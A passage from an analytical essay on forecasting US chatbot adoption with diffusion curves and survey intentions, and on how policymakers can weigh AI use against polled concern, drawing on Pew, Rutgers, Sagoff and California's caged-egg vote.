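| Ceiling of 90% (*p* = 0.134, *q* = 0.118) | 23% | 34% | 44% | 53% | 60% | 72% |

With the lower ceiling, people mostly copy one another and new users soon run short, whereas with the higher one, imitation matters much less and growth lasts longer. Pew's earliest figure doesn't show which is right, because the curves, extended back to July 2023, give about 17% and 16%, and Pew found 18%. A survey in 2027 would not help much either, because the curves will be only about 1.4 points apart, which is less than Pew's usual margin of error. By 2030 the gap grows to 13 points.

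Surveys can help narrow the range of ceilings. In February 2026, 40% of chatbot non-users, or about 20% of all adults, said they were "not at all likely" to use one within a year. If they never start and everyone else eventually does, chatbot use will level off at about 80%. This is a reasonable middle value, but use could rise above it, as American internet use eventually passed the ceiling implied by even the firmest refusals in 2000. A careful forecaster would run the model with several ceilings, perhaps from 65% to 95%, and report the whole range.

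The basic Bass model also assumes that nobody stops using the technology, that the number of potential adopters is fixed, and that people remain free to adopt it. A curve fitted to British sales of GM tomato purée in 1996 and 1997 would not have predicted that supermarkets would withdraw it in 1999.

### A forecast of chatbot use in February 2027

Pew's 2026 survey contains enough information to compare these methods on one forecast. It found that 49% of US adults used chatbots. The table groups the 2,502 non-users in the sample by how likely they said they were to use one in the next 12 months, and gives an assumed rate at which each group will start.

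| Answer | Share of non-users | Assumed share who start | New users, as a share of all non-users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely or very likely | 5% | 80% | 4.0% |
| Somewhat likely | 16% | 40% | 6.4% |
| Not sure | 12% | 20% | 2.4% |
| Not too likely | 27% | 10% | 2.7% |
| Not at all likely | 40% | 5% | 2.0% |
| Total | 100% | – | 17.5% |

The assumed rates are guesses, because Pew's report gives no earlier answers to this question from which to calculate real ones. The total is plausible because it is a little lower than the share of Americans without internet access who went online between March 2000 and March 2001, which was at least a fifth.

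A forecaster could instead take the answers literally and count only people who called future use likely as future users. This gives two possible forecasts, depending on whether "somewhat likely" counts as a yes.

Past growth gives two more estimates. Chatbot use rose from 33% of adults in August 2024 to 49% in February 2026, or 16 points in 18 months. If it keeps rising by the same number of points each year, it will gain 10.7 points in the next year. Alternatively, the same fraction of the remaining non-users could start using chatbots each year. Non-users fell from 67% to 51% of adults, so about 17% of them started per year.

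| Assumption | Calculation | Users in February 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the extremely or very likely start | 49 + 0.05 × 51 | 52% |
| The somewhat likely also start | 49 + 0.21 × 51 | 60% |
| Answers discounted as above | 49 + 0.175 × 51 | 58% |
| The same, but 5% of current users stop | 49 + 0.175 × 51 − 0.05 × 49 | 55% |
| Same yearly gain in points | 49 + 10.7 | 60% |
| Same fraction of non-users join | 49 + 0.166 × 51 | 57% |

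Five of the six forecasts lie between 55% and 60%. The lowest, 52%, would require growth to fall by about three quarters, and Navigator's polls on AI use in general show no sign of such a slowdown. Armstrong and colleagues recommend weighting forecasts equally unless there is a strong reason not to. With equal weights, the average of these six is 57%.

The discounted forecast depends more on the people who don't expect to use AI than on those keenest to start. If everyone in the keenest group started, instead of 80%, the forecast would rise by only half a point. Doubling the assumed rates for the two least willing groups would add 2.4 points, because those groups contain two thirds of all non-users.

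The trend forecasts have a different weakness, which is that Pew has changed its wording since 2024. The changes affect the measured growth in opposite directions, so the true yearly gain could be somewhat higher or lower than 10.7 points.

Forecasters could score all six forecasts against a Pew survey in February 2027 if it asked every respondent the 2026 question in the same words. The margin of error would be about 1.6 points, so a result of 57% would be strong evidence against the forecasts of 52% and 60% but could not distinguish between forecasts of 57% and 58%.

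Pew could learn more by interviewing the 2,502 non-users again, since they belong to a standing panel. The share of each group that had started using chatbots would replace the guesses in the first table with measured rates, which forecasters could then apply to the next year's answers. The interviews would also identify people who said they were likely to try a chatbot, did so once and gave up. Asking people about their intentions can change what they do, but Pew could check for this by comparing the people it asked with panel members it had not asked.

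### What experts expect by 2030

Few people have reason to think about AI use several years ahead, so forecasters also ask specialists. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a project of the Forecasting Research Institute, collects monthly forecasts from 339 experts in industry, universities and policy. The median expert expected that by 2030 AI would assist with 18% of US work hours and provide daily companionship for 15% of adults. According to the panel's report, these are about 4 times and 2.5 times the levels at the time, which implies starting points of about 4.5% and 6%.

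For work, 18% is just over seven hours of a 40-hour week, averaged over all workers, including those who never use AI. Executives told Yotzov and colleagues that they themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, or about 4% of a 40-hour week, which is close to the implied starting point.

The experts' starting point for daily companionship use is harder to reconcile with other surveys. Only 4% of Pew's respondents ever used chatbots for companionship, let alone daily. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a broader measure from 2,028 British adults, of whom 4% used AI daily for companionship, social interaction or emotional support. Another 4% did so weekly, and a third had done so in the past year. To reach 15% in five years, daily use would have to grow by about 20% a year from the experts' starting point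 and about 30% a year from the British one.

Under a very loose definition, the United States may already have reached 15%. Imagining the Digital Future (2026), the Elon University centre that classed 27% of adults as companion users, found that 66% of people who used chatbots daily fell into that category. If this also holds for the 24% of adults whom Pew found to be daily chatbot users, then:

0.66 × 24 ≈ 16%

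These people use a chatbot every day and have used AI for at least one of Elon's seven purposes, but they may not seek company from it every day. The forecast could therefore turn out right or badly wrong in 2030, depending on which survey forecasters use to score it.

Experts' answers depend on wording as much as the public's do. A reader commenting on *Introducing LEAP*, a post about the panel, pointed out that a question about slow, moderate and rapid AI progress asked what percentage of panel members would choose each scenario in December 2030. Someone who answers 30% for a scenario is predicting what share of the panel will choose it, not how likely it is to come true.

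### Technologies that people remember

Long-range forecasts also commonly rely on comparisons with earlier technologies. These can mislead because people remember the technologies that succeeded much better than the ones that disappeared. Suppose the public is reluctant to adopt 100 new technologies, and 20 of them later become common. If people remember 15 of the successes and 5 of the failures, then three quarters of the technologies they remember became common, compared with one fifth of all 100.

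Products that people quietly ignored are likely to be missing from any list of famous cases of technology adoption and rejection. 3D televisions were promoted heavily from 2010, and the main manufacturers had stopped making them by 2017, but hardly anyone now cites viewers' dislike of the glasses as a case in which early reluctance predicted the outcome. The failure of GM food in Europe is better remembered because people fought over it.

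Research on purchase intentions may also overrepresent successful products, because companies have the most reason to keep surveying buyers of products that are selling. Armstrong and colleagues, for example, tested their methods on cars and mobile phones. To find out how often people adopt products they were first reluctant to use, researchers could list every new product that pollsters asked about in one year, such as 2010, and trace what happened to each.

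The internet's history shows that most of the people who refuse a technology can later adopt it, but not how often this happens. Half of American adults already use chatbots, a share that most forgotten products never reached. It would be fairer to compare chatbots with all technologies that reached half the population, including any that later declined.

### Which signal to weight

The best evidence depends on whether the forecast concerns use, approval or permission, and on how far ahead it looks.

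| Outcome | Within about a year | Ten years or more ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Use | The recent trend in use, adjusted for intentions about the specific product | Several diffusion curves, use by age group, and people's reasons for refusing |
| Approval | The average of several recent polls | Poll trends among people born in the same years, with a wide margin |
| Permission | Who decides, what they have said, and opinion among the people they answer to | Attitudes where opponents could block the technology, and its safety record |

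When predicting AI use over the next year, forecasters should give the most weight to the usage trend, because most people will go on doing what they do now. Stated intentions should change the forecast mainly when they have shifted since the last survey, or when past surveys show how many people act on them. General worry about AI deserves little weight. In a ten-year forecast, people's current intentions matter less than their reasons for them. People who refuse to use AI are more likely to change their minds if cost or unfamiliarity is keeping them away, or if seeing other people's experience can resolve their objection, as it did for many who waited to get a Covid-19 vaccine.

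Usage data are a poor substitute for polls in forecasting approval, since Americans' opinion of AI has not improved as chatbot use has grown. Approval can also change quickly, so an average of several polls is safer than the latest one. Long-range forecasts of approval deserve little confidence. Young people's opinions often replace those of older people as generations pass, but young Americans are currently both the heaviest chatbot users and the most pessimistic about AI, and nobody knows whether they will stay that way.

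Stated attitudes deserve more weight in forecasting whether a technology will be permitted than in forecasting whether people will use it, provided they come from people who can influence the decision. National polls were a poor guide to which states would allow driverless taxis, whereas opposition in a few countries was enough to stop new GM crops across the EU. Forecasters should therefore first identify the body that makes the decision, then look at the attitudes of the voters, customers or workers who can put pressure on it.

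A technology can't be widely used where the law forbids it, so it is better to forecast legal permission and use separately. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a state will allow driverless taxis within five years, and that 15% of its adults would ride in them if it did. Multiplying the two gives an expected share of 9%, but the actual share would be close to zero if the state refused and about 15% if it agreed.

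## How policymakers can weigh use against stated concern

Policymakers have to ask what use of AI and concern about it reveal about people's interests, as well as what each predicts. People may keep using a product that harms their neighbours, or fear one that does them a lot of good, so even a good forecast of how many people will use AI is not enough to decide what a government should do about it.

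### The case for trusting behaviour

In *Marc Andreessen's 2026 Outlook*, a January 2026 episode of The a16z Show, Marc Andreessen argued for trusting behaviour over stated opinion. Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which produces the podcast, said that social scientists can ask people what they think or watch what they do, and that the results often differ. He said American voters tell pollsters that AI will ruin everything, but "they're all using AI". He described people asking ChatGPT how to answer an angry partner, sending it photos of a skin condition, and using it to finish a report due on Monday.

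His explanation is that people express opinions heatedly when they get the chance but act more calmly and rationally. This is partly right, because a person who uses a chatbot for a report has to live with the result, while a careless answer to a pollster has no consequences for the person who gives it. But people also misjudge products they use. Participants in the experiment with small tasks expected the chatbot to save far more time than it did.

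Andreessen claims that what people do "ultimately" wins over what they say. His firm invests heavily in AI, and CSIS's *Beyond P(doom)* notes that he sits on a council that advises the US president on science and technology. His financial interest is a reason to check the claim rather than dismiss it. The claim held for the internet, but British shoppers were buying GM tomato purée before a controversy led supermarkets to withdraw it.

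In May he went further, according to a summary of The a16z Show's *Marc Andreessen on Builder Culture in the Age of AI* (2026). He attributed negative polls on AI to push polling, which means wording questions to produce a particular answer. Push polling cannot explain why five surveys with different questions and probability samples all found more Americans negative than positive. He also cited a poll in which AI ranked 29th among voters' concerns. That is a better argument, since it suggests that many worried people would rather see politicians deal with something else first. But it also relies on a poll, and a low ranking doesn't mean that voters are content with current policy.

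### What users say AI is worth to them

Most people pay nothing for chatbots, so sales figures show little of what users gain. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, estimated the gain by asking American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for money. Each person saw one offer, which the researchers picked at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. They then fitted a curve to the answers:

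chance of accepting *p* dollars = Λ(*α* + *β* ln *p*)

Λ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The researchers estimated *α* and *β* from the answers. The median user's value is the offer at which the chance of accepting reaches 50%. To find the mean, they added up the share of users who would refuse at each price from $0 to $500.

In March 2026 the mean was $124.50 a month and the median about $11. Multiplying the mean by the estimated number of adult users gives the total benefit:

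$124.50 × 115.33 million × 12 ≈ $172 billion a year

In *What is generative AI worth?*, Nguyen estimates that generative AI's total value to its users was $183 billion in July 2026, up from $116 billion a year earlier by the same method. The growth since March came from new users, as the average value per user fell slightly.

These totals depend heavily on a minority of users. Half would give up AI for a month for about $11, and if everyone valued it at that median, the total for March would be about $16 billion. But 12% of users refused even $500, and the calculation leaves out any value above that. If those users had needed $1,000, the mean would rise by $60 (0.12 × $500).

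The figures also come from a hypothetical question. Nobody lost access or received any money, so the survey has the same weakness that Andreessen finds in polls about AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that their analysis of welfare is incomplete because it leaves out effects on other people. They also asked about one person giving up AI while everyone else keeps it, so the answers can't show whether AI users are in a product market trap like the one among TikTok users. The estimate is most useful as a rough guide to what current users would lose if a rule took their tools away.

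### Consumers and citizens

Even a perfect measure of private benefit would leave out people's views about what is good for society. In *Economic Theory and Environmental Law*, the philosopher Sagoff (1981) distinguished what people want for themselves from what they think best for the community. Markets reveal the first kind of preference, while politics is supposed to let people express and debate the second. Sagoff pointed out that Americans who supported strict air quality rules for wilderness areas might never visit them, and were more likely to use energy whose production would pollute those areas.

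An economist could reply that these people value clean air, and that a survey can measure how much they would pay for it. Sagoff called this a category mistake, like asking the colour of the square root of four. A view about what the community should do is a belief, and testing it means examining the reasons for it. A price measures only how strongly someone holds it. Supporters of teaching creationism in public schools might raise a lot of money, but this wouldn't show that they were right.

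In *At the Monument to General Meade* (2000), Sagoff describes a seminar he taught near the Civil War battlefield at Gettysburg. To provoke his students, he proposed auctioning the battlefield to the highest bidder. When one student objected, he offered to count what she would pay to protect it. She answered that she had said what society ought to do, not what would make her better off. Sagoff's young son had once enjoyed a meal at the McDonald's by the battlefield, but a family can eat there and still think the restaurant should be somewhere else. Similarly, a person can use a chatbot every day and believe that AI should have no role in parole decisions.

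Sagoff's argument limits what polls can prove as well as what markets can. If concern about AI is a belief to be judged on its reasons, a majority in a survey doesn't make it correct. His view supports hearings and legislative debate, where people have to defend their positions, more than following the polls. His distinction is hard to apply to AI, because someone who says AI will harm society may mainly fear losing her own job.

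### Californians and caged eggs

In November 2018 California's voters approved Proposition 12, which banned the sale of eggs from caged hens. Vukina, Oh and Moschini (2025), in *Animal Welfare Ballot Initiatives and the Vote-Buy Gap*, matched the results in 18,837 voting precincts with supermarket sales. On average, 62% of voters supported the ban, but only 15% of the eggs sold that year were cage-free, a "vote-buy gap" of 47 percentage points. Both figures record behaviour, so the gap cannot come from people telling pollsters one thing and doing another.

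Vukina and colleagues explain it without supposing that people have separate preferences as consumers and as citizens. Let *λ* be the amount a shopper would pay to keep the hens behind one dozen eggs out of cages. Conventional eggs cost *p₁* and cage-free eggs cost *p₂*, and *N₁* other shoppers buy conventional ones. Then:

she buys cage-free eggs if *λ* > *p₂* − *p₁*

she votes for the ban if *λ* > (*p₂* − *p₁*) / (1 + *N₁*)

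Cage-free eggs cost $1.37 more per dozen on average. Suppose a shopper's *λ*, the value she places on switching one purchase from conventional to cage-free eggs, is only one cent. She buys conventional eggs because the extra cost exceeds that benefit. But if 1,000 other shoppers also buy conventional eggs, she votes to ban them, because the ban would switch 1,001 purchases, which is worth $10.01 to her, and would still cost her only $1.37.

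As the model predicts, the gap was larger in precincts where cage-free eggs cost more relative to conventional ones. This only weakly supports the model, because a higher price would reduce cage-free sales and widen the gap regardless of why people voted as they did.

An experiment with real food and money casts doubt on the idea that people vote for a ban because it changes many purchases at once. Paul, Lusk and colleagues (2019) had people choose a snack and then vote on whether to ban snacks made with eggs from caged hens. About 80% of those who had chosen such a snack voted to ban it. If the idea were right, the gap between choices and votes would be larger in groups of about 50 than in groups of about five. But Lusk, in *Why don't we vote like we shop?*, reports that it was larger in the small groups. Giving people clear information about the eggs did not close the gap. The remaining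 possibility, he writes, is that people have different preferences when they shop and when they vote, which is close to Sagoff's view. Even the larger groups were tiny compared with a state's electorate, so the experiment does not rule out the simpler model.

On either explanation, people can consistently buy a product and want the law to forbid it. The same applies to AI, because one person who gives up a chatbot barely changes AI's effect on society, whereas a law changes what everyone does. The comparison is limited, though, because Californians voted on a specific rule about a product with an obvious substitute, while most polls about AI regulation describe neither the rule nor its drawbacks.

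### When use is not consent

Use is weakest as evidence of consent when the harm falls on someone other than the user. People's use of a chatbot does not show that a data centre's neighbours accept its noise, and a company's use of AI to screen job applicants does not show that the applicants accept it. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, a July 2026 survey of 5,154 adults, 27% used AI every day, but fewer than one in ten would let it decide on its own who gets a job, a loan, a college place or parole, or which patients have a medical procedure first.

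Usage figures also leave out benefits to people who don't use AI. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey, 57% expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research, which could help patients who never open a chatbot. Policymakers would therefore misjudge AI's overall effect if they counted only benefits to users or only harms to non-users.

Some people use AI because they have to. Rutgers found that 44% of employed adults used it for work and 31% said their job required it. If everyone who was required to use AI did so, about seven in ten of those who used it at work were required to. Their use may still benefit them, but it does not show that they would have chosen it.

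Choices also depend on what people know. In 2008 California held an earlier vote on hen cages. Faunalytics' *The Effect Of Proposition 2 On The Demand For Eggs In California* reports that demand for cage-free eggs in San Francisco and Oakland rose by 180% before that vote, but did not change in places without one. Shoppers' earlier purchases apparently reflected a lack of information about cages as well as a lack of concern. Chatbot users may similarly change their habits if they learn more about how companies handle their data or how often the answers are wrong.

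People make most choices under pressure or without full information, so policymakers cannot set a choice aside for that reason alone. They need evidence that better information or less pressure would have changed the decision. The parents' bids for AI subscriptions are one example, since they rose with the share of other teenagers using AI.

### What Americans ask for

Many Americans who want AI strictly regulated also use it. In the Rutgers survey, 59% said AI should be strictly regulated because of its risks, while 25% favoured minimal regulation to promote innovation. Since 72% had used a major AI tool, at least 31% of adults must have both used AI and wanted strict regulation, which means at least 43% of users wanted it. The true share could be much higher, since 48% of daily users said they were worried about AI, compared with half of all adults.

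In the Annenberg survey, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% said it had done too much. Concern about AI doesn't fully explain this, because 43% of those who expected AI to have a very positive effect on the country also said the government had done too little. Rutgers used volunteers and Annenberg a nationally representative sample, so their similar results are more persuasive together than either is alone.

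Most people also want to know when AI is judging them. In the Rutgers survey, 76% wanted employers to disclose when they use AI to evaluate workers or applicants, 77% wanted schools to disclose when they use it to evaluate students, and fewer than 6% disagreed with either. These answers are more useful to legislators than a general call for strict regulation, because they describe something a law could require.

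### How much weight the answers can bear

Critics of these polls can object that people give up little by stating concern. Norwood, Tonsor and Lusk (2019), in *I Will Give You My Vote but Not My Money*, gave more than 3,500 people hypothetical choices between supporting government action on a social issue and donating their own money. AAEA's *Putting Your Money Where Your Political Mouth Is* reports that 10% to 25% approved of public action but would not donate. These people are a minority, and the egg model shows that their refusal can be reasonable, because one donation achieves little while a law makes everyone contribute.

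People might also support a ban because they know a single vote rarely decides anything. The snack experiment counts against this, since people in small groups, whose votes mattered more, were no less willing to vote for a ban they would have to live with. The bans also had a downside, because between 22% and 43% of people who had bought a cookie bought nothing once only the more expensive ones were left.

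Support for the egg rules seems to have lasted after they took effect. Faunalytics' *Are Consumers Willing To Give Up Animal Welfare Regulations?* describes a survey of 3,000 people in California, Massachusetts and Nevada, which all require eggs to be cage-free. About a third would not vote to repeal the rule for any saving, and the average saving needed to win a vote for repeal was 37% to 39%. The question was hypothetical, but it included a price. Pollsters could do the same for AI by asking whether people would support a safety rule that added $5 a month to a subscription or delayed new models by a year.

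Opinion also varies with the wording of the question and the respondent's party. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a wide gap between the parties on AI's risks, while Rutgers found a narrow gap on regulation.

| Share who… | Source | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| were confident in AI to act in the public interest, late 2024 | Rutgers | 56% | 45% |
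| were confident in AI to act in the public interest, summer 2026 | Rutgers | 44% | 56% |
| want AI strictly regulated, summer 2026 | Rutgers | 62% | 57% |
| say the government has done too little to regulate AI, early 2026 | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 77% | 53% |
| call AI's risks very serious, September 2026 | YouGov | 53% | 29% |

The party with more confidence in AI changed between the two surveys, while overall confidence stayed at about 46%. A Republican replaced a Democrat as president in that time, so many people probably judge AI partly by who is in government. This may also explain why the parties are 24 points apart on whether the government has done too little but only five points apart on strict regulation, since people can treat the first question as a judgement of the current administration. Confidence in AI is therefore a poor basis for a rule that has to outlast a change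 of president. Support for regulation looks firmer, because majorities of both parties favour it on both questions.

Limited knowledge is another reason for caution. Rutgers asked people to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, and respondents got 48% right on average. Daily users got 49% right, although 82% said they understood the basics of how AI works. Using AI every day evidently teaches people little about it, so low knowledge weakens the case for trusting use as much as concern. People can still know what they value without knowing how the technology works. A parent needn't understand a chatbot to want a human to mark her child's exam, but her estimate of how often chatbots make mistakes deserves little weight.

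### Four decisions that need different evidence

A product safety rule might require chatbots to direct anyone who mentions suicide to a crisis line. Usage records can show how many conversations the rule would affect. If it made chatbots more annoying, the estimates of user benefit give a rough idea of the cost, with a 1% loss of value equal to about $1.8 billion a year. Polls show that the public wants the government to act, but neither polls nor usage records show how often chatbots respond dangerously or whether the rule would help. To find out, a regulator needs incident reports and tests that compare the same chatbot with and without the safeguard, including how often the safeguard interrupts people who are in no danger.

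Families' use of AI deserves less weight than usual in decisions about limiting it in schools, because parents may buy it only to stop their children falling behind. Their views on a rule for all students deserve more weight, since no family can change what its neighbours do. But parents can't easily observe how AI affects learning. To measure its effect, a school district could block AI in a random half of its schools for a year and then test all students without it. The district would also have to track use at home, because a ban may do little for learning if students just use AI at home instead.

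A state considering AI software for its parole board can learn almost nothing from how many people use ChatGPT, because prisoners cannot choose another parole board and the software does a different job. Stated attitudes matter more because the decision needs public trust. In the Rutgers survey, 26% would let AI assist with parole decisions but not make the final decision. However, respondents may have been comparing AI with an ideal board rather than a real one. The state should test the software on past cases, compare its errors with the current board's for different groups of prisoners, and check that prisoners can challenge a mistake. If the software proved clearly fairer, officials would have a reason to try to persuade the public, but not to hide the purchase.

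Slowing the development of more advanced AI is the hardest of these decisions to base on either use or stated concern. The $183 billion estimate measures the value of tools people already have, which they could keep during a slowdown. A slowdown would delay or prevent future improvements, and current users can't report what those are worth. Support for strict regulation also doesn't imply support for a slowdown, since a person may want tougher rules on today's products and faster progress on medical AI. Policymakers would need expert assessments of how likely and severe the dangers are, and of whether developers would use the extra time to reduce them.

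Policymakers would also need to know whether other developers would slow down. Andreessen said in January that rivals seem to catch up quickly once one company shows that something is possible. His example was xAI, which he said matched the leaders in less than 12 months. If he is right, a pause by a single company or country would mostly change who is ahead. An agreement among several would be more effective, but only if each could check that the others were complying.
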